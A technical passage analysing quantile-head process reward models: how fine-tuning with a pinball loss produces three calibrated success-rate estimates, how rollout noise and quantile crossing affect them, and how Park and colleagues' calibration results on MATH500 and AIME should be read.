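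The paper's introduction gives a simpler account, in which fine-tuning changes only the new last layer, but the settings in its appendix also include the LoRA corrections. This difference affects what the PRM can learn. If only the last layer is trained, the heads can reweight the information already in h but cannot change h. Ordinary PRM training does not reward storing in h, for instance, whether a particular 1-billion-parameter model tends to fail at this kind of algebra. With the corrections in earlier layers, fine-tuning can add some of this information, though not very much at rank 2.

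Fine-tuning can separate two prefixes that the original PRM scored the same, because the network still processes the whole text. For example, a PRM might give 0.8 both to a promising first step in a geometry problem and to the tenth step of a routine calculation, even if the policy model succeeds from the first in 20% of attempts and from the second in 80%. A simpler repair, such as a formula that lowers all high scores, would have to give both prefixes the same new score. Park and colleagues say that fine-tuning can use context such as the question's category and the step's position.

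LoRA also keeps the original weights, so a program can still compute the old score by switching the corrections off and using the old last layer. A user can then rank solutions by the old score, which may already rank them well, and use the new heads to decide how many solutions to request.

Park and colleagues write that a single forward pass gives both scores. If only the last layer had changed, the original and changed versions of it could simply read the same hidden state. But the corrections are inside the network, so the hidden states differ from the first corrected layer onwards. A program then has to carry two versions through the remaining layers, either in one batch or one after the other. This still takes much less storage than two separate PRMs, but it takes more computation than producing one score.

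### The loss for one prefix

The weighted quantile loss (wQL) for a prefix is the average pinball loss of the three heads, with the estimated success rate p̃ as the target:

wQL = (1/3) · Σ [τ · max(0, p̃ − r_τ) + (1 − τ) · max(0, r_τ − p̃)].

The sum runs over τ = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Suppose 2 of 8 completions were correct, so p̃ = 0.25, and the heads output 0.10, 0.40 and 0.80.

| Head | Output | Error | Factor | Loss |
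|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.15 too low | 0.1 | 0.015 |
| τ = 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.15 too high | 0.5 | 0.075 |
| τ = 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.55 too high | 0.1 | 0.055 |

The three losses add up to 0.145, so the wQL is about 0.048. The 0.9 head has by far the largest error but a smaller loss than the 0.5 head, because its estimate is meant to lie above most success rates.

For this prefix alone, the loss is lowest, at zero, when all three heads output 0.25. The loss on any single example is likewise lowest when the heads agree, so their outputs spread out only because the PRM has to give similar outputs for prefixes that look similar but have different success rates.

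Suppose the targets are the success probabilities of the ten indistinguishable prefixes listed earlier, which range from 0.05 to 0.90. The average wQL is 0.135 if all three heads output the mean, 0.45, but falls to about 0.073 if they output the quantiles 0.05, 0.35 and 0.85. Most of the remaining loss comes from the 0.5 head, and no other outputs could reduce the loss further as long as the PRM cannot distinguish the ten prefixes. A PRM that learned to distinguish them could bring the heads' outputs closer together and reduce the loss again. The gap between the outer heads therefore depends on how precisely the PRM can estimate the success probability from the text, and it can vary from prefix to prefix.

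### How the heads move apart

Now suppose an overconfident PRM gave the same prefix, with p̃ = 0.25, a score of 0.9. After the initialisation, all three heads output 0.9, which is 0.65 too high. Apart from the common factor of 1/3, gradient descent pushes each head down with strength 1 − τ. This is 0.9 for the 0.1 head, 0.5 for the 0.5 head and 0.1 for the 0.9 head, so the 0.1 head gets nine times the downward push of the 0.9 head.

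If every completion of another prefix succeeds, p̃ is 1 and the three heads' predictions are too low. The loss now pushes them up with weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. One overestimate by the 0.1 head therefore balances nine underestimates, so its prediction settles near the 0.1-quantile of the success rates for similar prefixes.

The ratio of nine applies to the gradient, but the changes in the weights also depend on the training algorithm. Adam, a common choice for language models, divides each weight's gradient by its typical recent size, which removes much of the difference in speed between the heads. It preserves the balance between upward and downward pushes within each head, and that balance determines the value the head converges to.

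Training adjusts the weights that feed into the sigmoid, so the gradient at the output is also multiplied by the sigmoid's slope, r(1 − r). At r = 0.9 the slope is 0.09 for all three heads, so the ratio of nine doesn't change. At r = 0.99 the slope is only 0.0099, so a head that starts there gets about a ninth of the gradient it would get at 0.9, even though its error is larger.

Cross-entropy does not have this weakness because its derivative with respect to r contains a division by r(1 − r), which cancels the derivative of the sigmoid and leaves a gradient of r − p̃. The wQL lacks this division, so it is slow to correct scores that are confident and wrong. Such scores were common. In some of their tests, Park and colleagues found a noticeable peak of errors close to 1, which means the model gave scores near 1 to prefixes from which almost every completion failed. Fine-tuning still lowered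 the scores considerably, so the small gradient did not prevent learning.

### Nothing in the loss keeps the heads in order

Each term of the wQL contains the output of only one head, so no term compares the heads, although they affect one another indirectly through the shared hidden state and LoRA corrections. The 0.1 head can therefore predict a higher value than the 0.5 head for some prefixes, which is called quantile crossing. True quantiles are always in order, so crossing happens only when the heads make errors, and heads trained on 500 questions can make errors large enough to cause it.

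Crossing is hard to rule out because each head is a linear function of h before the sigmoid, like the straight lines for Belgian food spending. The lines for the 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles are far apart at an income of 1,000 francs, but they converge at lower incomes and would cross at about 164 francs. No household in the data is that poor, so the crossing does no harm there. Two heads also cross somewhere unless their weights are identical and only their constants differ. Because the hidden state has thousands of numbers instead of one income, it is much harder to tell whether a new prefix lies on the side where the lower quantile's prediction exceeds the higher one's.

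Crossed outputs do have a higher loss than the same outputs in the right order. Suppose the head at the lower level τ₁ outputs a, the head at the higher level τ₂ outputs b, and a is greater than b. Swapping the two outputs reduces their summed pinball loss by

(τ₂ − τ₁) · (a − b),

whatever the success rate turns out to be. If the 0.1 head outputs 0.40 and the 0.5 head 0.30, the reduction is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. With p̃ = 0.25, for example, the sum falls from 0.160 to 0.120. A program can therefore sort the three outputs before using them and never increase the wQL. Sorting restores the order, but both estimates may still be far from the true quantiles.

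*Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) gives an example of crossing in a related model with eleven heads, trained on a PRM's hidden states. Neighbouring quantile levels are 0.1 apart in that model, compared with 0.4 in the model with three heads, so the true quantiles are usually closer together and a smaller error can reverse the order of two of them.

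## Why one estimated success rate per prefix is enough

Each training example gives the three heads only one number, the estimated success rate p̃, not separate low, middle and high estimates. The heads can still learn all three quantiles because a quantile describes a group, and the training data include many prefixes that the PRM represents similarly but that have different success rates. The Belgian food data also have only one spending figure per household.

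### Five prefixes that look alike

Suppose five training prefixes have nearly the same hidden state, so the PRM must give all five the same outputs. Their estimated success rates are 0, 1/8, 2/8, 4/8 and 7/8. Under the pinball loss, each rate above a head's output pushes the output up with strength τ, and each rate below it pushes the output down with strength 1 − τ. The table shows the sum of these pushes for several possible outputs.

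| Head | Output | Upward push | Downward push | Output then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 0.1 | 0.05 | 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 | 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 | falls |
| τ = 0.5 | 0.20 | 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 | 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 | rises |
| τ = 0.5 | 0.30 | 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 | 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 | falls |
| τ = 0.9 | 0.80 | 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 | 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 | rises |
| τ = 0.9 | 0.90 | 0 | 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 | falls |

The heads converge to 0, 0.25 and 0.875, the quantiles of the five rates, although the lowest head only approaches 0 because a sigmoid never reaches it. A PRM trained with squared error or cross-entropy would output the mean, 0.35, which is higher than three of the five rates.

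In practice, different prefixes rarely have identical hidden states, but the heads give similar prefixes similar outputs because the PRM has limited ability to distinguish them. A network flexible enough to memorise the training data could output p̃ from all three heads for every training prefix and bring the loss to zero. The three outputs would then have no spread on the training data and probably too little on new prefixes.

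Low-rank corrections and dropout make it harder for the PRM to memorise individual prefixes, but it could still memorise how hard each of the 500 training questions is. The quantiles its heads predict would then reflect only the variation within questions, and would be too close together for a new question of unknown difficulty.

### Why a single rollout would be too little

One rate per prefix is enough only because each rate summarises several rollouts. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, using X-ray scans as an example. Suppose a model gives each scan in a large group a 50% chance of showing a bone that needs a cast. Every scan may be ambiguous, with doctors split evenly on each one, or half the scans may clearly show that a cast is needed and the other half that it is not.

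If one doctor labels each scan, half the labels are "yes" whether the scans are ambiguous or clear-cut, and no training method could tell the two cases apart. Two independent labels per scan do separate them, because doctors disagree about half of the ambiguous scans and none of the clear-cut ones.

With one rollout per prefix, a group of prefixes that each have a 0.5 chance of success would produce the same distribution of outcomes as a group in which half the prefixes always succeed and half always fail. With eight rollouts per prefix, the estimated success rates cluster around 0.5 in the first group and are all 0 or 1 in the second.

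Ahdritz and colleagues prove that the distribution of success rates estimated from k labels approaches the distribution of the true probability p at a rate of 1/√k. For right-or-wrong outcomes, their bound is 1/(2√k), or about 0.18 for eight rollouts. In the worst case, the estimated rates would have to move by this much on average to match the true distribution. They also show that k labels are enough to recover the first k moments, which are the averages of p, p², and so on up to pᵏ. Two labels are therefore enough to recover the variance of p, but not its quantiles.

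### What the spread between the heads means

The gap between the outer heads measures how much success rates vary among training prefixes that the PRM's features do not distinguish. Each prefix has a single success probability, so outputs of 0, 0.25 and 0.875 describe the group of prefixes it resembles.

Park and colleagues describe the low estimate as a quantile of the posterior distribution for p, and Ma and colleagues also refer to a "calibrated posterior". A posterior distribution combines prior expectations about an unknown quantity with evidence. The description fits if the prefix is drawn at random from the same population as the training data and its hidden state is the only evidence. The prior is then the distribution of p in that population, and the posterior is the distribution of p among prefixes with that hidden state.

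A full posterior would also include uncertainty about the fitted quantiles themselves, since a different set of 500 training questions would have produced somewhat different heads. The pinball loss yields one estimate of each quantile, without a measure of this uncertainty. Suppose the PRM can recognise some unusual type of problem, and the training data contain just one such prefix, with 6 successes in 8 rollouts. A flexible enough PRM would output 0.75 from all three heads, so they would have no spread where the evidence was thinnest. A Bayesian with a uniform prior on p would put the 0.1-quantile at 0.51 and the 0.9-quantile at 0.87.

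Park and colleagues name two sources of uncertainty, limited model capacity and limited training data. The heads can represent uncertainty from limited capacity, because a limited model groups unlike prefixes together, but they represent uncertainty from limited data poorly.

Papers on uncertainty use the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for this distinction, but apply them differently. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the data, and epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* (2023) notes that, from a Bayesian perspective, quantile regression captures only aleatoric uncertainty. Ahdritz and colleagues would call the variation of p within a group epistemic, because it arises when a predictor puts different cases together.

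The two uses are compatible. Once the features are fixed, differences among look-alike prefixes act as noise that more data of the same kind cannot remove. Better features could remove this noise, so it also reflects a lack of knowledge. On either reading, the gap between the heads does not include uncertainty about the network's weights.

### Unfamiliar problems

The gap between the heads is therefore an unreliable sign that a problem is unfamiliar. Each head is a formula fitted to the training prefixes, and it still produces a number for a prefix unlike any of them. At an income of 200 francs, less than any household in the Belgian data earned, the lines for the 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles are only about 12 francs apart. The gap is small there because the two straight lines converge, so it doesn't show how such poor households would have spent their money.

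A PRM could make the same kind of error. If the opening steps of a new type of problem resemble those of familiar ones, the heads might output 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 even though the policy model always fails.

*CLEAR* (2025) criticises quantile regression on these grounds, even with a conformal correction, which shifts the predicted quantiles according to the errors on held-out data. This correction does not account for epistemic uncertainty, which is typically large where training data are sparse. *CLEAR* proposes prediction intervals that combine both kinds of uncertainty.

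*Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* (2026) compares quantile regression with Monte Carlo dropout in a deliberately extreme test, where a time series changes its behaviour after training. Monte Carlo dropout repeats a prediction with random parts of the network switched off and measures how much the answers differ. Its uncertainty estimates tended to grow after the change, but not enough. Quantile regression had no signal for this kind of uncertainty.

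Other methods also performed poorly under distribution shift in a larger comparison. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested 12 methods, including quantile regression, on seven engineering datasets. The prediction intervals were meant to contain the true value 95% of the time. The hardest tests included predicting the strength of concrete older than any in the training data. In these tests, the average coverage of the 11 methods that always gave an interval fell to between 40% and 75%, and Lawal and colleagues detected no systematic difference in how the methods ranked.

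Wider intervals did not always solve the problem either. Gaussian processes, whose intervals usually widen away from the training data, sometimes reached full coverage only with intervals twice as wide as the whole range of the target. The twelfth method could decline to answer, and on average it did so on 85% of the hardest cases. Choosing settings by their performance on familiar data did not help, because gains on that data were almost unrelated to gains in the hardest tests.

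These tests show that a gap that is right on average for familiar cases can be badly wrong for unfamiliar ones. None of them involved PRMs, so they don't establish how the three heads behave on unfamiliar mathematics.

### The heads also learn the noise in p̃

The training target p̃ is a success rate measured from only eight rollouts, so it can differ from the true rate. This random error also affects the heads, and the argument so far has not included it.

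Park and colleagues do not work out how large this effect is, but an example can be calculated from the binomial distribution for eight independent rollouts. Suppose every prefix in a group has a success probability p of exactly 0.5. There is no uncertainty about p, so all three heads should output 0.5. But the estimated rate still varies. It is 0.125 or less with probability 3.5% and 0.25 or less with probability 14.5%, so its 0.1-quantile is 0.25. By symmetry, its 0.9-quantile is 0.75. Random variation in the rollouts alone therefore puts the outer heads' outputs 0.5 apart.

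The table gives the same calculation for four groups. Within each group, every prefix has the same p.

| True p | Mean of p̃ | 0.1-quantile of p̃ | Median of p̃ | 0.9-quantile of p̃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.875 | 1 | 1 |

The mean of p̃ is always p, because eight rollouts produce 8p successes on average, but the quantiles of p̃ can differ from p. At p = 0.05, all eight rollouts fail 66% of the time, so the median of p̃ is 0 even though every prefix in the group has some chance of success. At p = 0.95, the median is 1, which is an overestimate.

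The 0.1 head's best output is 0 whenever p is 0.25 or less, because all eight rollouts then fail with a probability of at least 10%, which makes the 0.1-quantile of p̃ equal to 0. The loss therefore doesn't reward the head for distinguishing a group that succeeds a quarter of the time from one that succeeds once in a thousand attempts. A real PRM would usually output something above 0, partly because it has to give similar outputs to prefixes with higher rates. For a program that sets budgets, the head's error is on the cautious side and mainly wastes samples.

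### How much of the spread is noise

The variance of p̃ within a group of look-alike prefixes has two parts:

Var(p̃) = Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)] / N,

where N is the number of rollouts per prefix and E is the average over the group. The first part is real variation between prefixes. The second is rollout noise, because a prefix with success probability p produces estimates with variance p(1 − p)/N. The formula adds the variance of the prefixes' average estimates, which are the true values of p, to the average variance around them.

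For the earlier list of ten success probabilities from 0.05 to 0.90, Var(p) is 0.09 and E[p(1 − p)] is 0.1575. With eight rollouts, the noise adds 0.1575/8, or about 0.02, to the variance, so the standard deviation rises only from 0.30 to 0.33. The 0.1 quantile falls from 0.05 to 0, the 0.5 quantile rises from 0.35 to 0.375, and the 0.9 quantile rises from 0.85 to 0.875. Most of these shifts are small, but a program would treat a success probability of 0 very differently from one of 0.05.

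Noise makes up 18% of the variance in this varied group and all of it in the group where every p is 0.5. The noise therefore matters most when the PRM is good at telling prefixes apart, because little real variation then remains within each group. Better features can reduce Var(p) to zero, but the heads will still spread by the amount of the rollout noise.

One can estimate the noise from the existing data. If K of N rollouts succeed, K(N − K) / (N(N − 1)) equals p(1 − p) on average. For 2 successes in 8 rollouts, it is 12/56, or about 0.21. Averaging this quantity over a group and dividing by N gives the noise term, and subtracting that term from the variance of p̃ gives an estimate of Var(p). This estimates how much of the group's spread comes from real differences in p, but it does not correct the heads.

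In the proof of their guarantee for sample budgets, Park and colleagues assume that one can observe the true success probabilities of held-out prefixes. They concede in a footnote that the observed values may be noisy and add that more rollouts can reduce the noise. If every p is 0.5, going from 8 to 64 rollouts reduces the standard deviation of p̃ from 0.18 to 0.06 and brings the outer quantiles to 0.42 and 0.58.

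Running 64 rollouts from each of 80,000 prefixes would take about 5 million completions instead of 640,000. Running 64 from each of only 10,000 prefixes would keep the total at 640,000. Dropping most of the prefixes might do little harm because neighbouring prefixes in a solution are so similar, but Park and colleagues did not compare the two designs.

Testing the heads on new values of p̃ will not reveal the problem if those values also come from eight rollouts. For example, if every p is 0.5, outputs of 0.25 and 0.75 are also the correct quantiles of the new estimates. Ma and colleagues choose when to stop training by checking how often measured outcomes fall below their predicted quantiles, so this check can't separate rollout noise from real variation.

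### Statistical work on noisy outcomes

Economists face a similar problem when people misreport their wages in surveys. Hausman, Liu and colleagues (2019) show in *Errors in the Dependent Variable of Quantile Regression Models* that random errors in the outcome bias the slopes from quantile regression but not those from least squares. In one of their simulations, the true slope for an input is 1.105 at τ = 0.1 and 2.460 at τ = 0.9. After they added noise with a variance of 4, ordinary quantile regression gave average slopes of 1.261 and 2.245.

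The noise thus made the slopes more alike, even though it pushes the outer quantiles of p̃ apart. Both can happen because a slope measures how a quantile changes with an input. If everyone's outcome contains the same kind of noise, the distribution widens, and low and high outcomes appear to respond more similarly to the input. For quantile heads, the analogous error would be a gap between quantiles that varies too little from prefix to prefix.

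This result does not transfer directly, because Hausman and colleagues assume that the noise is independent of the true outcome, while rollout noise depends on the true success rate p. It is largest at p = 0.5 and disappears at 0 and 1. *Endogenous Quantile Regression with Measurement Error in Dependent Variable* (Su, 2026) extends their method to inputs related to unobserved differences between people, but still assumes independent noise. Su also notes that errors in outcomes have received far less attention than errors in inputs.

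Jochmans and Weidner (2018), in *Inference on a Distribution from Noisy Draws*, allow the noise to depend on the true value. One example is the effect of individual teachers, estimated from pupils' test scores. The estimated effects are typically more spread out than the true ones, and the leading error in their quantiles is proportional to 1/m, where m is the number of measurements per teacher.

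A quantile estimate can be corrected by calculating it from all the measurements and again from each half, then doubling the full result and subtracting the average of the two half results. This cancels the leading error, which is twice as large in the half results.

With eight rollouts, this correction can fail completely. If every p is 0.5, the 0.1- and 0.9-quantiles of p̃ are 0.25 and 0.75 with either four or eight rollouts, so the correction changes nothing. The method assumes continuous measurements, but success rates from so few rollouts can take only a few values.

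The success counts contain more information about the distribution of p than the raw rates suggest. Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Populations of Parameters*, consider a large number of coins, each tossed twice. If a quarter of the coins land heads twice, a quarter land tails twice and half land heads once, nearly all of them must be close to fair. The raw rates would put a quarter of the coins at 0 and a quarter at 1.

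Tian and colleagues show that, with t tosses per coin, the distribution of raw rates can differ from the true one by an amount proportional to 1/√t. Their method estimates the first t moments of the true distribution and then searches for a distribution that matches them. With enough coins, this reduces the error to the order of 1/t. No method can do better in general, because two distributions with the same first t moments produce the same distribution of counts. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (2019) shows that choosing the distribution that makes the observed counts most probable also achieves an error of order 1/t, provided t is small compared with the logarithm of the number of coins.

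These methods recover one distribution for a whole population, while a PRM needs a different one for each hidden state. The pinball loss on p̃ does not correct for the rollout noise. Li and colleagues instead train a PRM to predict a distribution over p that makes the observed success counts likely.

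## How well the three-head model is calibrated

Park and colleagues tested calibration on two sets of problems. The first, MATH500, resembles the 500 training questions. The second contains the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a much harder contest that was not used in training. Six policy models wrote the solutions. Two of them, R1-Llama-8B and R1-Qwen-7B, had learned to reason at length from the output of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. Park and colleagues fine-tuned the Qwen, Math-Shepherd and ReasonEval PRMs. Their detailed figures are for the Qwen PRM.

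### Overestimation before fine-tuning

For every prefix, Park and colleagues subtracted the estimated success rate p̃ from the original PRM's score. If the PRM were unbiased, these errors would balance around zero. Most were positive, so the PRM usually overestimated the policy model's chance of success.

The positive Brier score measures overestimation by squaring each overestimate and counting each underestimate as zero. For the original Qwen PRM, overestimates make up 71% to 92% of the ordinary Brier score on MATH500, depending on the policy model, and at least 96% on AIME.

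On MATH500 the problem is worst for the weakest model. The original PRM has a Brier score of 0.241 for Llama-3.2-1B and 0.101 for Qwen-2.5-7B. Llama-3.2-1B solves about 23% of these problems per attempt. The PRM's scores for it are less accurate as probabilities than a constant prediction of 0.23 for every prefix, which would have a Brier score of at most 0.23 × 0.77, or about 0.18, in the worst case where every prefix either always succeeds or always fails.

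Park and colleagues conclude that overestimation grows with weaker models and harder problems. Their AIME figures support the claim about harder problems better than the claim about weaker models. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.2-1B has the lowest Brier score of the six models on AIME (0.194) and R1-Qwen-7B has the highest (0.414), although R1-Qwen-7B solves the most AIME problems.

When nearly all errors are overestimates, the expected calibration error (ECE) is close to the average score minus the average success rate. By this estimate, the PRM's average AIME score is roughly 0.24 for Llama-3.2-1B, which almost never succeeds, and 0.65 for R1-Qwen-7B, which succeeds in 14% of attempts. The PRM evidently scores many of the small model's steps as bad. The R1 models may write steps that look sound but don't lead to a correct answer, which would make their failures harder to predict.

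Park and colleagues attribute the overestimation to a mismatch between strong and weak models. The MATH500 results fit this explanation, since the two Qwen-2.5 models, which are related to the model used to produce the training data, have two of the three lowest Brier scores. But the mismatch can't fully explain the AIME results, where the PRM's Brier score for Qwen-2.5-7B is also 0.289.

### Scores before and after

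The table gives each policy model's success rate from the bare question, and the Brier score of the Qwen PRM before and after fine-tuning. The score after fine-tuning uses the 0.5 head.

| Policy model | MATH500 success | Before | After | AIME success | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 0.2414 | 0.0692 | 0.4% | 0.1936 | 0.0029 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 0.2045 | 0.1210 | 2.7% | 0.2274 | 0.0414 |
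| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 69.7% | 0.1541 | 0.1271 | 9.3% | 0.3302 | 0.0727 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.9% | 0.1008 | 0.0818 | 8.9% | 0.2894 | 0.0721 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67.3% | 0.1614 | 0.0888 | 7.8% | 0.3846 | 0.0782 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 0.1480 | 0.0828 | 14.1% | 0.4144 | 0.0694 |

The Brier score and the ECE both fell in all twelve cases, but the size of the drop varied a lot. On MATH500, the Brier score fell by 71% for Llama-3.2-1B but by less than 20% for the two Qwen-2.5 models, whose scores the original PRM had inflated less.

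Individual predictions can still be far off. Qwen-2.5-7B's Brier score of 0.0818 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.29, its square root. Some of this error comes from noise in the target, but with eight rollouts the noise adds at most 0.25/8, or 0.031, to the expected Brier score. Subtracting 0.031 from the score leaves a typical error of at least 0.22.

Park and colleagues describe the errors after fine-tuning as roughly unbiased, with a mean near zero, but overestimates still account for 61% to 84% of the Brier score on MATH500. Both can be true if the overestimates are fewer than the underestimates but larger. Large overestimates are also the errors that would leave a program with too few samples.

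One measure, average calibration error (ACE), seems to get worse. On MATH500, the reported ACE rose from 0.098 to 0.123 for Qwen-2.5-7B and from 0.110 to 0.113 for R1-Qwen-7B. ACE uses the same kind of bins as ECE but gives each bin equal weight, however few predictions it holds. For example, if one bin has 60% of the predictions and a gap of 0.30, and a second has the other 40% and a gap of 0.05, the ECE is 0.20 and the ACE is 0.175.

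However, the "before" values behind these increases look wrong. For all six policy models on MATH500, the ACE before fine-tuning equals the ECE to four decimal places. ACE and ECE weight the bins differently, so they should not match for all six models unless every bin holds the same number of predictions, and on AIME they differ widely. The most likely explanation is a copying error in the table. If so, readers can't tell from the published figures whether ACE rose for these two models.

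Math-Shepherd's PRM behaved much like Qwen's. ReasonEval was already fairly well calibrated, but fine-tuning still improved its calibration. The Qwen PRM started out poorly calibrated but ended up better calibrated than the other two.

### Three ways to remap a score

Park and colleagues compared their method with three standard methods that adjust the PRM's score without changing the PRM.

Temperature scaling divides both logits by a number T before the softmax. A developer picks the T that gives the lowest calibration error on a set of examples with known success rates. A score of 0.9 becomes 0.75 with T = 2 and about 0.55 with T = 10. It can never drop below 0.5, let alone to a 5% chance of success, because dividing both logits by T doesn't change which is larger.

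Isotonic regression has no such limit. It fits a step function from old scores to success rates and requires only that a higher score never map to a lower rate. Suppose prefixes with scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 have success rates of 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.6. The second and third rates are in the wrong order, so the algorithm replaces both with their average. The new scores are 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6.

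Histogram binning divides the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals and replaces every score in an interval with the average success rate there. If prefixes that score between 0.8 and 0.9 succeed 55% of the time, each of them gets 0.55.

These methods can do well when a PRM overestimates everything by a similar amount, as it tends to for Llama-3.2-1B on MATH500, but they did poorly on AIME. Suppose a score of 0.9 corresponds to a 60% success rate on ordinary competition problems and a 5% rate on AIME. A remapping fitted to the ordinary problems turns 0.9 into 0.6 for both, because the score is its only input. More data from ordinary problems would make the 0.6 more precise but would not correct the error on AIME.

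The fine-tuned PRM can also use the text of the question. In Park and colleagues' tests, it had a lower Brier score than the three remappings, with the clearest advantage on AIME.

### Always predicting failure

The AIME scores are low partly because success there is so rare. Predicting 0 for every prefix gives a Brier score equal to the average of p̃², which cannot exceed the average of p̃. That average should be close to the policy model's success rate when it starts from the question alone, since the prefixes come from its own solutions. The two are not exactly equal, because longer solutions contribute more prefixes.

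For Llama-3.2-1B, a program that always predicts failure would have a Brier score of at most about 0.004 and an ECE of about 0.004. The fine-tuned PRM has a Brier score of 0.0029 and an ECE of 0.0041, and a model could get near-perfect scores like these without being able to tell one AIME prefix from another.

Llama-3.1-8B is a worse case for the PRM. Always predicting failure would give a Brier score of at most about 0.027 and an ECE of about the same size. The fine-tuned PRM has a Brier score of 0.041 and an ECE of 0.078, so always predicting failure would probably have scored better on both.

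For R1-Qwen-7B, which succeeds more often, this kind of bound doesn't show whether the PRM beats a constant output. A constant output of 0.14 would have a Brier score of at most 0.121, and the PRM's is 0.069, but the constant's true score could be well below 0.121. Park and colleagues give no figure for the best constant.

The PRM did, however, learn to vary its estimates between benchmarks, which a constant prediction cannot do. To be calibrated, the version fine-tuned for Llama-3.1-8B must give fairly high estimates on MATH500, where that model succeeds almost half the time, and very low ones on AIME. It managed most of that shift without seeing any AIME problems in fine-tuning. Whether it can also distinguish promising AIME prefixes from hopeless ones remains doubtful.

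### Fine-tuning or the quantile loss?

Unlike the remappings, the three-head model has both a new loss and adjustable weights inside the network. Its better results therefore show that fine-tuning a PRM on a policy model's own success rates works better than converting the PRM's scores, but not that the quantile loss works better than another loss.

Park and colleagues report no control that uses the same PRM, prefixes and low-rank corrections but has a single output trained with cross-entropy or squared error on p̃. They object to predicting the mean because it leads to sample budgets that are too small for many prefixes. This is an argument for the 0.1 head, but their calibration tests measure the 0.5 head.

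The control would in theory have an advantage on those tests, because the mean, rather than the median, minimises the Brier score. For the earlier group of ten indistinguishable prefixes, with success probabilities from 0.05 to 0.90, predicting the mean (0.45) gives a Brier score of 0.09, while predicting the median (0.35) gives 0.10.

The difference between predicting the median and predicting the mean grows when success rates are mostly near 0 or 1. Suppose six of ten look-alike prefixes always fail and the other four always succeed. Predicting the median, 0, gives a Brier score of 0.40 and an ECE of 0.40. Predicting the mean, 0.4, gives a Brier score of 0.24 and an ECE of zero. A perfectly trained 0.5 head can therefore look badly calibrated. Prefixes near the end of a solution tend to form such groups because their success rates are mostly 0 or 1.

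The three-head model improved on measures that favour a mean-trained head, which was not tested and might well have matched it or done better. The median could still work better in practice, for instance if a few odd prefixes among only 500 questions affect it less, but that is a guess without a direct comparison.

### Nobody checked the outer heads

Coverage is the natural test of a quantile head's calibration. About 90% of new prefixes should have a success probability at or above the 0.1 head's output, and about 90% should have one at or below the 0.9 head's output. Park and colleagues report neither figure. This is a serious gap because the 0.1 head sets the number of samples, and good Brier scores for the 0.5 head are only weak evidence that the 0.1 head is calibrated. In their 2026 re-test of quantile heads, Ma and colleagues compare predicted quantiles with outcomes at many quantile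 levels.

Coverage measured against p̃ can mislead when success is rare. For Llama-3.2-1B on AIME, the average p̃ is 0.0042. Since the smallest nonzero p̃ is 1/8, at most 3.4% of prefixes can have a p̃ above zero, and the rest are exactly 0. A sigmoid never outputs exactly 0, so the 0.1 head would exceed nearly all of the estimated rates and its coverage would be below 4%, even if it output 0.001 each time, a negligible error. A useful test would need either a small tolerance or many more rollouts per prefix.

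There is a general reason to expect the coverage to fall short. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation*, studied quantile regression under ideal conditions, where the true quantile is a linear function of bell-curve inputs and the fitted formula has the right form. With d inputs and n examples, and d much smaller than n, they proved that a fitted quantile at a level τ above 0.5 has a coverage of roughly

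τ − (τ − 1/2) · d/n.

At τ = 0.9 with ten examples per input (d/n = 0.1), the coverage is about 0.86. The error is symmetric for low quantiles, so at the same ratio about 14% of outcomes would fall below a fitted 0.1-quantile instead of the intended 10%.

The shortfall comes from errors in the slopes, which put the fitted quantile too high for some inputs and too low for others. These errors lower coverage on average. If outcomes are normally distributed, the 0.9-quantile lies 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. A prediction half a standard deviation too high covers 96% of outcomes, and one too low by the same amount covers 78%, so the average is 87% instead of 90%. Bai and colleagues also found that errors in the constant term can push coverage either way, but in their setting the slope errors always have the larger effect.

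Coverage is much worse when there are more inputs than examples. If the noise is symmetric, gradient descent then finds a formula that passes through every training point, and its coverage is about 50% whatever level the developer asked for. In the paper's experiments on real data, linear models under-covered mildly and neural networks severely.

How far this applies to the three heads depends on whether we count prefixes or questions as examples. With a hidden state of 4,000 numbers and 80,000 prefixes, d/n is 0.05 and about 12% of outcomes would fall below the 0.1 head's output, which is tolerable. But the prefixes come from only 500 questions, and prefixes from the same question are much alike. If we count questions, d/n is 8 and the formula no longer holds. The heads also start at the old score and may stop training before they fit the data closely, which should help. Bai and colleagues'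 result therefore predicts that more than 10% of outcomes will fall below the 0.1 head's output, but how many more has to be measured.

### What critics in reinforcement learning add

Evidence on the loss itself has to come from a related problem, training the critic in proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO is a common method for training language models on rewards. Its critic is a second network that predicts the reward that will follow from each partial answer, and the policy model learns from the difference between the actual reward and the prediction. If the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, the mean reward from a partial answer is its success probability p, so an ordinary critic and a PRM trained on success rates estimate the same quantity.

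A quantile critic such as QR-DQN predicts quantiles of the reward itself, which carry little information about p here. Most of the studies also judge a critic by how well the policy model performs after training, which is only indirect evidence of calibration.

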